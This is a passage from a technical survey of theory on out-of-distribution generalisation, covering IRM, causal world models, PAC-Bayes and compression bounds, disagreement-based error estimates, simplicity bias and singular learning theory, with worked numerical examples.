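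Aaronson and colleagues also trained a linear model on US census records from California to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, and tested it on records from Texas. The data had 711 columns, and a penalty on the weights controlled how many the model used. With about 100 columns, its accuracy was 87.5% on held-out Californians and 86.8% on Texans. With about 700, it was 87.6% on Californians and 77.3% on Texans. This result fits the theorem but, as they point out, does not test its condition, because they measured the shift in each column separately and do not know which columns the correct rule uses.

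### Rules that hold in several environments

Training data from several sources may show which features to trust. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most cows in the training photographs stand on green pasture and most camels in desert, so the network can do well by classifying the background. But if 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90% in another's, the link between grass and cows varies by country, while the link between an animal's shape and its name stays the same.

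A second example has three variables. X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂:

Y = X₁ + noise with variance s

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

X₁ also has variance s, which is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. The best linear prediction of Y from both variables gives X₂ a weight of s/(s + 1), which is 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. The best prediction from X₁ alone is X₁ itself in both environments. If a new environment sets X₂ to a million, any rule that gives weight to X₂ predicts Y badly, while predicting Y from X₁ alone works as before.

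Some domain-adaptation methods match feature distributions across environments, which would fail here because the variance of X₁ changes. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) instead looks for a representation (a set of features computed from the input) on which one classifier is optimal in every training environment. Among such representations, it chooses the one with the lowest training error. In practice, training adds a penalty that grows as the classifier gets further from optimal in any environment.

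*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves that invariant risk minimization (IRM) can fail even with unlimited data from each environment. In the paper's model, an input is a reversible mixture of invariant features, whose relation to the label never changes, and environmental features, whose averages for each label vary between environments. If the mixture is linear, the optimum of IRM is the best invariant rule only when there are more training environments than environmental features.

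For example, suppose two background features average 3 and 1 for cows in one country, and 1 and 3 in another. For camels the averages are the negatives of these, and the noise is the same everywhere. The sum of the two features then averages 4 for cows in both countries, so the same classifier on this sum is optimal in both. IRM therefore keeps this classifier, although it uses only the background. A third country with averages of 3 and 3 would rule it out, because the sum would average 6 and the best classifier would need a different weight. Ruling out every such combination of a thousand background features takes more than a thousand environments.

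For nonlinear mixtures the failure is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a rule that looks invariant on the training data:

1. Draw a ball around the average environmental features for each label in each training environment, large enough to contain nearly all the examples.
2. Inside the balls, predict from the invariant features alone.
3. Outside the balls, predict from all the features, as ordinary training would.

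If there are 1,000 environmental features and the radius is about 40% larger than an example's typical distance from the centre, less than 10⁻⁵⁴ of the training data lies outside the balls. The penalty is therefore almost zero, and no realistic amount of data would reveal the difference. In a new environment whose averages are far from those in training, almost every input lies outside the balls. If the background's correlation with the label has also reversed strongly enough, the rule is wrong on nearly all of them. The theorem proves that such a rule exists and scores well, but not that training would find it.

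Tests on source data cannot distinguish this rule from the invariant one, but only this rule has a branch that uses the background. A researcher could look for that branch in the weights, or overwrite the activations that encode the background and see whether the output changes. This would show which features the network uses, but not whether shape will still predict the label in a new environment.

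### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, instead assumed that an agent performs well under many distribution shifts, and proved that it must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

A causal network describes the environment. It consists of a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and the probability of each variable given its direct causes. The agent observes some of the variables and makes a decision, and a known utility function scores the result. A shift is an intervention that sets or transforms variables from outside, or a random mixture of such interventions. The agent receives a description of the shift but no new training. Its regret is the best possible expected utility minus the expected utility it achieves.

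If the regret is zero under every such shift, the agent's decisions determine the whole causal network upstream of the utility. If the regret is small, they determine an approximation, which may omit weak causal links and has errors that grow in proportion to the regret. The theorem holds for almost all environments, and exceptions require exact numerical coincidences. It also assumes that the decision does not alter the variables that affect the utility. For example, labelling an image does not alter the image.

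In the proof, an observer deduces probabilities from the points at which the agent changes its decision. For example, suppose a doctor decides whether to treat a patient. Treatment scores +1 if the patient is ill and −1 if not, and no treatment scores 0. The observer wants to know p, the chance that a patient is ill when an intervention has prevented exposure to a toxin.

1. Under that intervention, the expected score of treatment is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. If p is 0.2, this is −0.6, so the best decision is not to treat.
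2. Under another intervention, which makes every patient ill, treatment scores +1.
3. Apply the first intervention with probability q and the second otherwise. The expected score of treatment is q(2p − 1) + (1 − q).
4. As q rises from 0 to 1, the best decision switches when this score reaches zero. For p = 0.2, that happens at q = 0.625.
5. An observer who sees the doctor switch at 0.625 can solve the equation and obtain p = 0.2.

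Repeating this with every patient exposed gives a second probability, and if the two probabilities differ, exposure causes illness. The general proof starts from the utility and works backwards along each causal path, finding the unknown probabilities one variable at a time.

The theorem implies that no training procedure can produce an agent with low regret under all these shifts from source data alone, unless some further assumption settles the direction of causation. One could infer from such an agent's decisions which of two correlated variables causes the other, but data on the two variables do not in general determine this.

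The theorem gives no reason to expect a legible causal diagram in an agent's weights, so it implies less for interpretability than the paper's title suggests. Richens and Everitt call the agent's policy (its rule for choosing decisions) "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that an observer could compute one from the other. In the example, an agent could store the number 0.625 and handle every mixture of the two interventions perfectly. The probability 0.2 follows from that number, but nothing inside the agent has to represent 0.2, the toxin or the link between exposure and illness.

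Richens and Everitt's theorem also does not provide a guarantee for a trained network, because it assumes low regret under every shift, which is what a guarantee would have to establish. They also proved a converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to work out decisions with low regret. But a network might contain such a model and not use it. The first theorem could still help to predict failures, since an agent that lacks information about a relevant causal link must have high regret under some shift. A researcher would then have to prove that the information is absent, and failing to find it is not proof.

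### Extensions to goals, actions and memory

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, removed the restriction on the agent's decisions, so their version covers agents whose actions change the environment, such as a robot that moves objects in a factory.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, kept the environment fixed and varied the goals. Their agent pursues sequences of up to N sub-goals, and its chance of success is at least 1 − F times the best possible, where F is its failure rate. By offering it either-or goals and observing its choices, an observer can estimate the probability p that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error of the estimate is at most

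√(2p(1 − p) / ((N − 1)(1 − F)))

For p = 0.5, N = 51 and F = 0.1, the error bound is 0.105, and for N = 501 it is 0.033. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that only pursues immediate outcomes need not have learned anything about these probabilities.

The bound requires the same failure rate for every goal in the proof. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely on some goals, but a simplified version of the procedure still recovered the probabilities with low average error. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that such failures are unavoidable for agents that act only on the current state and the goal, unless the agent is optimal. For any fixed fraction of the best possible success rate, there is a sufficiently long goal on which the agent falls below that fraction.

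Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time, using only goals that depend on that transition. For F below one half, their error bound is

1 / (2(N + 1)(1 − 2F)) + F · p(1 − p) / (1 − 2F)

With p = 0.5, N = 51 and F = 0.1, this gives 0.043, less than half the earlier figure. However, their certification algorithm takes the true value of p as an input and checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with it, so it can audit an agent only on transitions whose probabilities are already known.

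All these results extract the model from the agent's behaviour. Richens and colleagues present this as an advantage over mechanistic interpretability, because it requires no access to activations and does not depend on the architecture. They concede that a probe may find knowledge their method misses, for instance in an agent that has learned how its environment works but plans badly.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a result about internals. Its agent gets no description of its environment and has to infer from experience which one it is in. The agent acts only on its memory and its goal, so if its memory is the same in two environments, so are its choices. If near-optimal behaviour in both environments passes through a shared state where no action is good in both, a near-optimal agent must have different memories at that state in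 the two environments. The separation between these memories approaches 100% as the agent approaches the optimum.

A probe on the memory should therefore be able to tell the two environments apart, which gives interpretability researchers something specific to look for. By a second theorem, the local transition probabilities can be decoded from memory, but only if the memory is enough to predict the values of a rich set of test goals. Neither theorem implies that the decoder is simple.

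### New combinations of familiar parts

Many unfamiliar inputs consist of familiar parts. Suppose a restaurant charges the price of the starter plus the price of the main course. Soup with fish costs 15, soup with steak 22 and salad with fish 17. Any additive rule that fits these prices must price salad with steak at 22 + 17 − 15 = 24, although that meal was not in the data.

The general theorem assumes that the correct function and the model are both sums with one term for each part. If the model is right on one base combination and on every combination that differs from it in a single part, it is right on all combinations, because changing a part has the same effect whatever the other parts are. With five courses and 100 dishes for each, there are ten billion possible meals, and the prices of 496 of them determine the prices of all the others.

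The guarantee requires both the model and the restaurant's prices to be additive. A non-additive model can fit the three known prices and still give any price for salad with steak. Even an additive model is wrong if the restaurant sells that meal at a discount.

A researcher could check whether a trained network is additive by examining its computation. Components of a transformer add their outputs to the residual stream, but later components apply nonlinear functions to the total. This can make the effect of one part depend on another, so a proof of additivity would have to bound that interaction. Examining the network can't show whether the task itself is additive, because that depends on how the data are generated.

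Real tasks rarely reduce to sums, so Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and Shastry, in *When Does Composition Compose?*, propose a more general framework in the style of PAC learning. They define compositional faithfulness as how accurately a model's internal operation for combining parts matches the true one. Compositionally faithful models need exponentially fewer training examples than unconstrained models, and the bound on their error has separate terms for the quality of the representation, its reliability and the limited sample. The paper also proves that the combining operation can be identified uniquely up to a change of coordinates, so researchers who recover it by different methods should get equivalent answers.

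Karuturi and colleagues also derive a safety certificate that needs no data on new combinations, and they report tests on several language benchmarks with the language models LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Such a certificate is valid only if the task composes as assumed, and data without new combinations cannot establish that it does.

### Longer inputs

Inputs often fall outside the source distribution because they are longer than any training example. If the training examples have at most 50 symbols, the density ratio is infinite for any input with 51. Transformers generalise to longer inputs on some tasks but not others. To explain this, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues conjectured in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) that a transformer tends to generalise to longer inputs if a short program in the language RASP-L solves the task at every length.

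RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to what transformer layers can compute, and RASP-L leaves out operations that are hard to learn, such as most arithmetic on positions. A short RASP-L program can copy a text without repeated words. At each step, it finds where the last word it wrote appears in the original, then writes the word that follows. If words repeat, this program can jump to the wrong place. No short RASP-L program is known for parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. In the experiments, transformers generalised to longer inputs when copying without repeats, but not on parity.

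Huang, Yang and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024). They assume an idealised learner that considers only transformers that fit every input up to half of some length, and chooses one that is simple by a particular measure. If the task has a program in a related language, C-RASP, the chosen transformer is correct up to the full length, provided that this length is above some minimum, which the theorem does not specify.

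In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025), Chen, Ma and Li calculated how long training inputs must be for a learner to be right at every length, if it always returns the simplest rule consistent with its data. Their clearest case is the finite automaton, a machine that reads one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of internal states. If two automata with at most m states each give different answers on any input, they do so on some input of at most 2m − 2 symbols. So a learner that is given the correct answer for every input up to that length, and returns the smallest automaton that fits, is right at every length. For ten states, 18 symbols are enough. They also proved that there is no computable formula for the required length for context-free grammars, which can describe nested structures such as brackets.

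Parity needs an automaton with only two states, so this learner would learn it from inputs of at most two symbols. Transformers trained on much longer inputs still do not generalise parity to lengths beyond their training data. A guarantee for one learner can therefore fail for another that has the same data but a different measure of simplicity. Nobody has proved that ordinary transformer training finds the simplest solution in the sense that Huang and colleagues require.

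Izzo, Nichani and Lee gave bounds for one-layer and two-layer transformers in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025). They proved that generalisation occurs when shorter inputs from the training range can reproduce the network's internal behaviour on a longer input. For example, a network that depends only on the proportions of symbols behaves in nearly the same way on a long text and a short one with similar proportions. A researcher could try to verify this condition from the attention weights of a small transformer, but verifying it in a large one would require an account of every component whose behaviour changes with length.

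## Error bounds computed for trained networks

Researchers can compute an upper bound on the error of a single trained network instead of asking how many examples a learner needs. Most such bounds apply to new data from the source distribution, and even these are hard to obtain for deep networks.

### Why a bound for every possible network is vacuous

The bound for a finite set of rules H holds for every rule in H at once. Solved for the gap between training error and source error, it becomes

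gap ≤ √((ln(2|H|) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

A network with a million weights of 16 bits each can represent up to 2^16,000,000 rules, so ln|H| is about 11 million. With 50,000 training examples, the formula bounds the gap at about 1,050%.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed that a better way of counting rules would not solve the problem. They gave training images random labels and found that standard networks could still fit them almost perfectly. With ten classes, every rule has an error of 90% on new images with random labels, so such a network has a training error near zero and a source error of 90%. A bound that depends only on H and n has to cover this case, so it allows a gap of about 90 points even when the same network is trained on correct labels.

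The blog post *Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?* points out that even if a million rules fit the training data and do well on new data, the bound still depends on the one that fits but does badly. Other measures of complexity, such as the size of the weights, have not helped much. Jiang and colleagues found that many of them are negatively correlated with the actual generalisation gap, so they do not rank networks correctly. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed an example in which the bound stays vacuous even if H contains only the rules that training finds.

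### The PAC-Bayes bound

A PAC-Bayes bound gives some rules more weight than others. Before seeing the data, one chooses a prior π, which is a probability distribution over rules. After training, one chooses a second distribution ρ, the posterior, which may depend on the data in any way. The bound applies to a randomised network that draws its rule from ρ. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(ρ‖π), the average of ln(ρ(h)/π(h)) over rules h drawn from ρ. It is zero if ρ equals π, and it grows as ρ concentrates on rules to which π gave little probability. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample,

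error ≤ training error + √((KL + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n))

where both errors are averages over ρ. The proof has four steps.

1. Take one rule, fixed before the data arrive. Its training error is an average over n independent examples, so it rarely differs from the source error by much more than 1/√n. More exactly, the average of e^(2n·gap²) over all possible training samples is at most 2√n.
2. The prior does not depend on the sample, so the same limit holds after averaging over rules drawn from π. A positive quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the average of e^(2n·gap²) over π is at most 2√n/δ.
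3. Switch from π to ρ. For any quantity φ, the average of φ under ρ is at most KL plus the logarithm of the average of e^φ under π. With φ = 2n·gap², the average of 2n·gap² under ρ is at most KL + ln(2√n/δ).
4. Divide by 2n and take the square root.

With n = 50,000, δ = 0.05 and a KL of 5,000, the logarithm is 9.1 and the gap is at most √(5,009/100,000), or about 0.22. With a KL of 1,000,000, the bound is 3.16, which is vacuous. The number of weights does not appear in the formula, but it can affect the KL.

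The KL also measures compression. Suppose ρ puts all its probability on one rule, and π gives each rule a probability of 2^(−C), where C is the number of bits needed to describe it in a code fixed beforehand. Then the KL is C · ln 2, so a KL of 5,000 corresponds to a description of about 7,200 bits, or 900 bytes. Storing 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits. A network that has memorised them therefore gets a bound of 107% on its gap, which correctly guarantees nothing, while a network that has found a short rule can get a useful bound.

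Randomness in the weights has a similar effect. If a network works equally well after a small change to a weight, describing that weight takes fewer digits. Singular learning theory also starts from how many weight settings give nearly the same loss.

### Which network the bound covers

In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy obtained non-vacuous bounds for small networks with many more weights than training examples. They searched for a distribution ρ that made the bound small, so their guarantee covers a randomised network rather than the original. Zhou and colleagues (2019) obtained a non-vacuous bound for a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labelled photographs, by compressing the network. Their bound covers the compressed network, which is also partly randomised.

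Lotfi and colleagues extended compression bounds to language models in 2024. The usual loss for a language model has no maximum, because it is infinite if the model gives the actual next token (a word or word fragment) zero probability. They limited the loss by mixing the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over tokens. Their bounds apply to compressed versions of the models, which can perform considerably worse than the originals.

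Without such measures, the KL becomes very large. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (Vashishtha, 2026) computed ordinary PAC-Bayes bounds for six networks trained on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. The prior gave each weight a standard deviation of 1, but most of the networks lost accuracy when the noise added to their weights exceeded about 0.05. This difference adds about 2.5 units of KL per weight. The bound on test error rose from 45% for a linear classifier with 7,850 weights to 947% for a network with 4.2 million, although the measured test error fell from 7.7% to 0.8%.

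Vashishtha proposes a prior over data distributions instead of weights, and reports bounds of 8.8% to 9.4% for the convolutional networks. The proof does not support these figures because it requires the full divergence between the prior and posterior over data distributions. The reported bounds use the divergence that remains after dividing the data space into 256 cells, and this divergence can be much smaller than the full one.

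A more modest improvement uses the fact that different weights can compute the same function. ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, so doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it changes the KL without affecting any prediction. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, gave an algorithm that finds the best such rescaling. On MNIST and the CIFAR-10 image set, it typically made the KL four times smaller and halved the bound, which made some vacuous bounds non-vacuous. These bounds still cover randomised networks.

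*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) reports error bounds for 30 unmodified ImageNet networks with up to 645 million weights, but its proof contains a mistake. The proof treats the training images as fresh random draws even after fixing the trained network, which depends on them. The method divides the data into 200 regions and counts the training images in each. In the simplest version, the formula adds the same 36.65 percentage points to every network's training error. A lookup table that stores the training images and gives wrong answers for all others has zero training error, so the formula would give it an error bound of 36.65%, even though it is wrong on practically every new image.

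### What a change of distribution does to the bound

Suppose a network has a training error of 0.02, and the PAC-Bayes gap of 0.22 gives a source bound of 0.24. If no input is more than five times as likely under Q as under P, the density-ratio bound gives a target error of at most 5 × 0.24 = 1.2, which is vacuous. A sharper version of the PAC-Bayes theorem lowers the source bound to about 0.15, but the target bound is still about 0.75.

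Like sparsity, a short description does not help with the two bits that always agree in training, because "read the first bit" and "read the second bit" are equally short.

### A bound for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or code with tests. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, computed compression bounds for this kind of training with Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion weights. The base model is fixed in advance, so the bound charges only for the description of the changes that training makes. Zhu and colleagues keep these changes small in three steps:

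1. Train a "teacher" by reinforcement learning, with an adapter (a relatively small set of extra weights) added to the base model.
2. Train a "student" to imitate the teacher. The student is the same base model with only 3,984 adjustable numbers.
3. Round each of these numbers to one of five values.

For mathematics, the changes take 7,726 bits to describe. With 456,285 training problems and δ = 0.05, this gives a penalty of 7.7 percentage points. The randomness of the model's answers adds 1.0 point, and measuring training accuracy on a sample of 4,096 problems adds 2.2. The certified accuracy is therefore 10.9 points below the measured training accuracy.

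The bound covers the compressed student, which kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. In the four subjects tested, the student's certified accuracy was 6 to 11 points below its measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. Even the smallest standard adapter gave a vacuous bound.

The proof also requires the base model to be independent of the training problems. The mathematics problems come from a collection published in 2024, and Qwen3.5 appeared in February 2026, so its original training data may have included some of them.

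Extending the bound to a new distribution requires labelled problems from that distribution that were not used in training. The compression term then disappears. With 4,096 such problems and 64 answers to each, the margin is 2.4 points. This is an ordinary test-set confidence interval, except that it also accounts for the randomness in the model's answers, and it would hold just as well for the uncompressed teacher.

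Zhu and colleagues computed certified accuracies for all twelve pairs of different subjects, and nine were above the base model's accuracy. A student trained on mathematics had a certified accuracy on general knowledge 25.9 points above the base model's accuracy, while a student trained to write database queries had a certified accuracy on mathematics 4.0 points below the base model's. The source bound could not have predicted these results, which come from measuring each student on the target.

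Even on the source distribution, testing on 4,096 fresh problems would give a margin of 2.4 points instead of 10.9. The compression bound is more useful when there is no data to spare for testing, or when someone chooses among many models by their training scores, because it holds for all the models at once.

### A bound based on a network's features

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, base their bound on activations instead of weights. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to approximate activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. They record the pool of features that appear in 6,250 text sequences, then measure the language model's loss on 70,000 other sequences while allowing only features from this pool. The bound adds to this loss a term for the autoencoder's approximation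 error, a term for features outside the pool, and a penalty that depends on the number of possible pools of that size.

The bound covers the original model. For Gemma-2B, which has two billion weights, it is 13.6 bits per token, compared with 18.0 for uniform guessing. For the smaller GPT-2, it is 14.9, compared with 15.6. But the 70,000 sequences are held-out data, so they could serve as an ordinary test set. A standard confidence interval from that test would add less than 0.1 bit to the measured loss, while the penalty for choosing a pool adds about 7 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal concede that the standard interval is tighter, but defend their bound as an explanation of why the model generalises.

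The explanation is weak because the pool is hardly sparse. For GPT-2, it contains 24,390 of the dictionary's 24,576 features. If it contained all of them, only one pool would be possible, and there would be no penalty for choosing it.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also report a "feature explosion" on inputs far from the source distribution. They counted the features active at each token in English text, computer code and random tokens:

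| Input | GPT-2, average | GPT-2, maximum | Gemma-2B, average | Gemma-2B, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52 | 165 | 60 | 237 |
| Code | 60 | 203 | 64 | 382 |
| Random tokens | 79 | 419 | 78 | 3,840 |

On random tokens, the average number of active features rises by about 50% in one model and 30% in the other, and only Gemma-2B's maximum increases dramatically. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal suggest an alarm at 500 active features. In their data, GPT-2 never reaches 500 even on random tokens, and neither model reaches it on code. The alarm would therefore miss the kind of shift that is likely in practice. A high count is also not a measure of error, since a model may handle unusual inputs well.

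### Estimating target error from disagreement

If unlabelled target data are available, another method gives an error estimate for one particular classifier. Rosenfeld and Garg introduced it in 2023. For a trained classifier h and any other classifier c, let

Δ(h, c) = Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)] under Q − Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)] under P

Suppose the same rule f gives the correct labels on both distributions. The error of h is then its rate of disagreement with f, so err_Q(h) = err_P(h) + Δ(h, f) exactly. Without target labels, f is unknown. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore train a critic c that agrees with h on the source data and disagrees with it as much as possible on the target data. If Δ(h, f) is no larger than Δ(h, c), then

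err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + Δ(h, c)

plus a term for the limited samples. For example, suppose h has a source error of 5%, and the critic disagrees with it on 1% of source inputs and 20% of target inputs. The bound is 5% + 19% = 24%. With 10,000 examples from each distribution and δ = 0.05, the sampling term adds 2.7 points.

The domain-adaptation bound also uses disagreement, but its term D allows for the worst pair of rules in H. Here one of the pair is always the classifier being evaluated, which usually makes the bound much smaller. Mishra and Liu report that their bounds are non-vacuous and almost always valid in practice, while other estimates from unlabelled data often overestimate a classifier's performance, especially under large shifts.

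The guarantee is only "almost provable" because it assumes that Δ is at least as large for the critic as for the correct labels, which nobody can check without target labels. The argument for this assumption is that the critic is trained to make h look inaccurate, while the correct labels are not chosen for that purpose. However, training can still fail to find the worst critic because it maximises a smooth substitute for Δ, and the correct rule may lie outside the set of classifiers that the critic can represent.

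In the two-bit example, suppose h reads the first bit, and the bits always agree in the source data but differ on half of the target inputs. The critic "read the second bit" agrees with h on every source input and disagrees on half of the target inputs, so the error bound is 50%. This bound is exactly right if the correct label is the second bit, but far too pessimistic if it is the first. As with PQ learning, the method is useful only with a limited set of possible rules, but a set that excludes the correct rule can make the bound false.

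When some inputs are common in both distributions, training pushes the critic to both agree and disagree with h on them, which can make the critic more pessimistic than necessary. ODD, the method of Mishra and Liu, trains another classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, and uses it to reduce how much training rewards the critic for disagreeing on target inputs that look like source inputs. ODD also assumes that, where the distributions overlap, h is wrong no more often on target data than on source data.

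Across several datasets and training methods, Mishra and Liu obtained tighter bounds than Rosenfeld and Garg's method while keeping them reliable. Their theorem is no stronger for any given critic. The bounds are tighter because they use a less pessimistic critic, but this also leaves less room for error if the correct rule disagrees with h more than expected.

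## Theories of which solution training selects

In the two-bit example, "read the first bit" and "read the second bit" fit the source data equally well, so a network's behaviour on 10 and 01 depends on which rule training finds. One can calculate the outcome for a very simple model, such as a linear model that predicts the label as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose both weights start at zero and the model is trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the loss (a measure of error on the training data). Because the two bits always agree in training, both weights receive identical adjustments and end at ½. The model then outputs ½ on both 10 and 01, which matches neither rule.

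If the data record the first bit as 0 or 3 instead of 0 or 1, its weight grows three times as fast as the other, and training ends at w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = 0.1. The source distribution never produces inputs with only one bit on. On those inputs, the model outputs 0.9 when the first bit is on and 0.1 when the second is, so with a threshold of ½ its prediction follows the first bit. The units of measurement determined this rule, though they have nothing to do with which label is correct.

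### Simplicity bias

Many researchers believe that training tends to find simple functions, a tendency called simplicity bias. The clearest results are for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear operations between them. Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that, under certain conditions on the data and the initial weights, such a network learns separate patterns at separate times. In a two-layer network, the learned strength a of a pattern follows the equation

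da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where s is the pattern's strength in the training data. If a starts at 0.001, a pattern with s = 10 reaches half its final strength at time 0.46, and one with s = 1 at time 3.45. The network therefore fits the strongest patterns first. If the background of a photograph is more strongly linked to the label than the animal's shape is, this bias makes the network learn the background first.

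*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) lists simplicity bias among its open problems. Researchers have described this bias precisely only in special settings, and they do not know whether the relevant measure of simplicity is the length of the shortest program, the size of the smallest circuit, the size of the weights or something else. Even if they knew the measure, some solutions would still tie, such as the two one-bit rules.

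### Learning mechanics

The same paper, from April 2026, proposes a research programme called learning mechanics, by analogy with mechanics in physics. It would describe how a network's weights move during training, as classical mechanics describes how objects move under forces. Simon and colleagues give five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging:

- Some simplified networks have exact solutions. Besides deep linear networks, these include networks whose output is nearly linear in their weights, for which theorists can predict the average test error.
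- Very large networks simplify in the limit. As the number of units per layer goes to infinity, training either barely changes the network's internal features ("lazy" learning) or reshapes them ("rich" learning), depending on how the output is scaled.
- Simple empirical laws hold for some overall quantities. For example, test loss falls as a power law in computing power, data and network size.
- Theorists can separate the effects of some training settings. One result lets engineers tune the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) on a small network and reuse it on a much wider one.
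- Different systems often behave alike. Image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

The programme aims to predict averages accurately rather than prove rigorous worst-case bounds. Simon and colleagues say that classical learning theory gave clean guarantees for simple models, but that neural networks generalise better than those guarantees can explain. They accept the usual modern explanation, that networks are biased towards simple functions that generalise well, and argue that only studying training can show where this bias comes from.

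They also argue that the theory must include the structure of data, because no learning method does well on every possible dataset. Natural images, sounds and texts share statistical regularities, such as word frequencies that follow a power law. Networks may learn mainly from a small number of such statistics, but nobody knows which ones. Identifying them could help with OOD generalisation, because researchers could then check whether a target distribution shares them. But a law that predicts average loss on the source distribution cannot distinguish between two rules with the same source loss.

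Simon and colleagues compare mechanistic interpretability to biology and their own approach, learning mechanics, to physics. They call mechanistic interpretability largely qualitative. They hope to formalise its assumptions, such as that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and to explain how circuits form during training. They concede that learning mechanics alone is too low-level to answer questions about meaning.

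The main criticism of the programme is that it has had little practical use beyond rules for scaling training settings, and that engineers could have found even these by experiment or from toy models. The programme also does not try to find the algorithm that any particular network has learned, so it could not be used to audit one. Simon and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism. They expect a theory of large language models to take a long time, but argue that "local theories" of parts of the system are already useful. They leave the algorithms of individual networks to interpretability.

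### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory (SLT), developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, addresses the choice between solutions more directly. It describes a Bayesian learner, which starts with a prior distribution over weight settings and shifts probability toward those that predict the training data well, producing a posterior distribution.

The theory's central quantity is the learning coefficient λ, which is unrelated to the λ of the domain-adaptation bound. Near a solution, the weight settings whose loss exceeds the solution's by less than ε fill a volume that shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε shrinks. For two weights u and v with loss u² + v², this region is a disc with area proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If the loss is (u + v)², raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves it unchanged, so the region is a strip with width proportional to √ε, and λ = ½.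 If the data determine all d weights, λ is d/2, and redundant weights lower it. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, describe λ as the number of bits needed to specify a weight setting that is half as far from the truth.

The posterior probability of a solution depends on λ as follows.

1. With n training examples, a weight setting with average loss L gets a weight of e^(−nL), multiplied by its prior probability.
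2. Near the solution, settings whose loss is more than a few times 1/n above the minimum contribute almost nothing.
3. The remaining settings have a volume of about n^(−λ).
4. The solution's total weight is therefore about e^(−nL) · n^(−λ). Minus the logarithm of this is the free energy,

F ≈ nL + λ ln n

where a lower F means a higher posterior probability. (The full formula has some smaller terms.)

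Suppose n is one million and two solutions have zero loss, one with λ = 10 and the other with λ = 20. Since ln n is 13.8, their free energies are 138 and 276. The ratio of their posterior probabilities is n¹⁰, so the first solution is about 10⁶⁰ times as probable as the second.

If the solution with λ = 10 has a slightly higher loss, the amount of data determines which solution is more probable. With a loss difference of 0.001 per example, the λ = 10 solution is more probable up to about 117,000 examples, after which the lower-loss solution becomes more probable. SLT researchers call such a switch a phase transition.

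L and λ both come from losses on source data, so the formula does not determine how either solution behaves outside the source distribution. For a Bayesian learner, the excess loss on new source data is about λ/n, which is 0.00001 for the first solution and 0.00002 for the second. Under Q, either solution could be right on every input or wrong on every input. In the two-bit example, swapping the weights on the two bits turns one rule into the other without changing the source loss. Under a prior that treats the bits alike, both rules therefore have the same λ and the same posterior probability.

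### Choosing between two bracket rules

Wang and Murfet tested the theory on small transformers that learn to judge whether a sequence of brackets is correctly nested. The training data contain no sequences with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a wrong order, such as ")(". Two rules therefore fit the data perfectly, one that checks the nesting and one that only checks whether the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal. The excluded sequences show which rule a network has learned, because the nesting rule rejects all of them and the counting rule accepts them.

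Wang and Murfet took 30 trained networks whose behaviour on the excluded sequences ranged from pure counting to pure nesting. They measured how λ in each network would change if each training example were given more weight, and identified two useful kinds. "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for an extra pair of closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" sequences have nearly equal counts, but for much of their length more brackets have closed than opened. Both rules reject both kinds, so adding them to the training data does not directly favour either.

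They then trained 100 new networks on each dataset:

| Training data | Mean accuracy on excluded sequences, if nesting is correct |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| With more "almost nested" sequences | 0.4% |
| With more "almost equal" sequences | 49.7% |

The "almost nested" sequences raised λ substantially for nesting networks and hardly at all for counting ones. As the theory predicts, all 100 new networks learned to count. The "almost equal" sequences lowered λ for every network, though they were supposed to raise it for counting networks. It fell most for nesting ones. More networks did learn nesting, but not by the intended mechanism.

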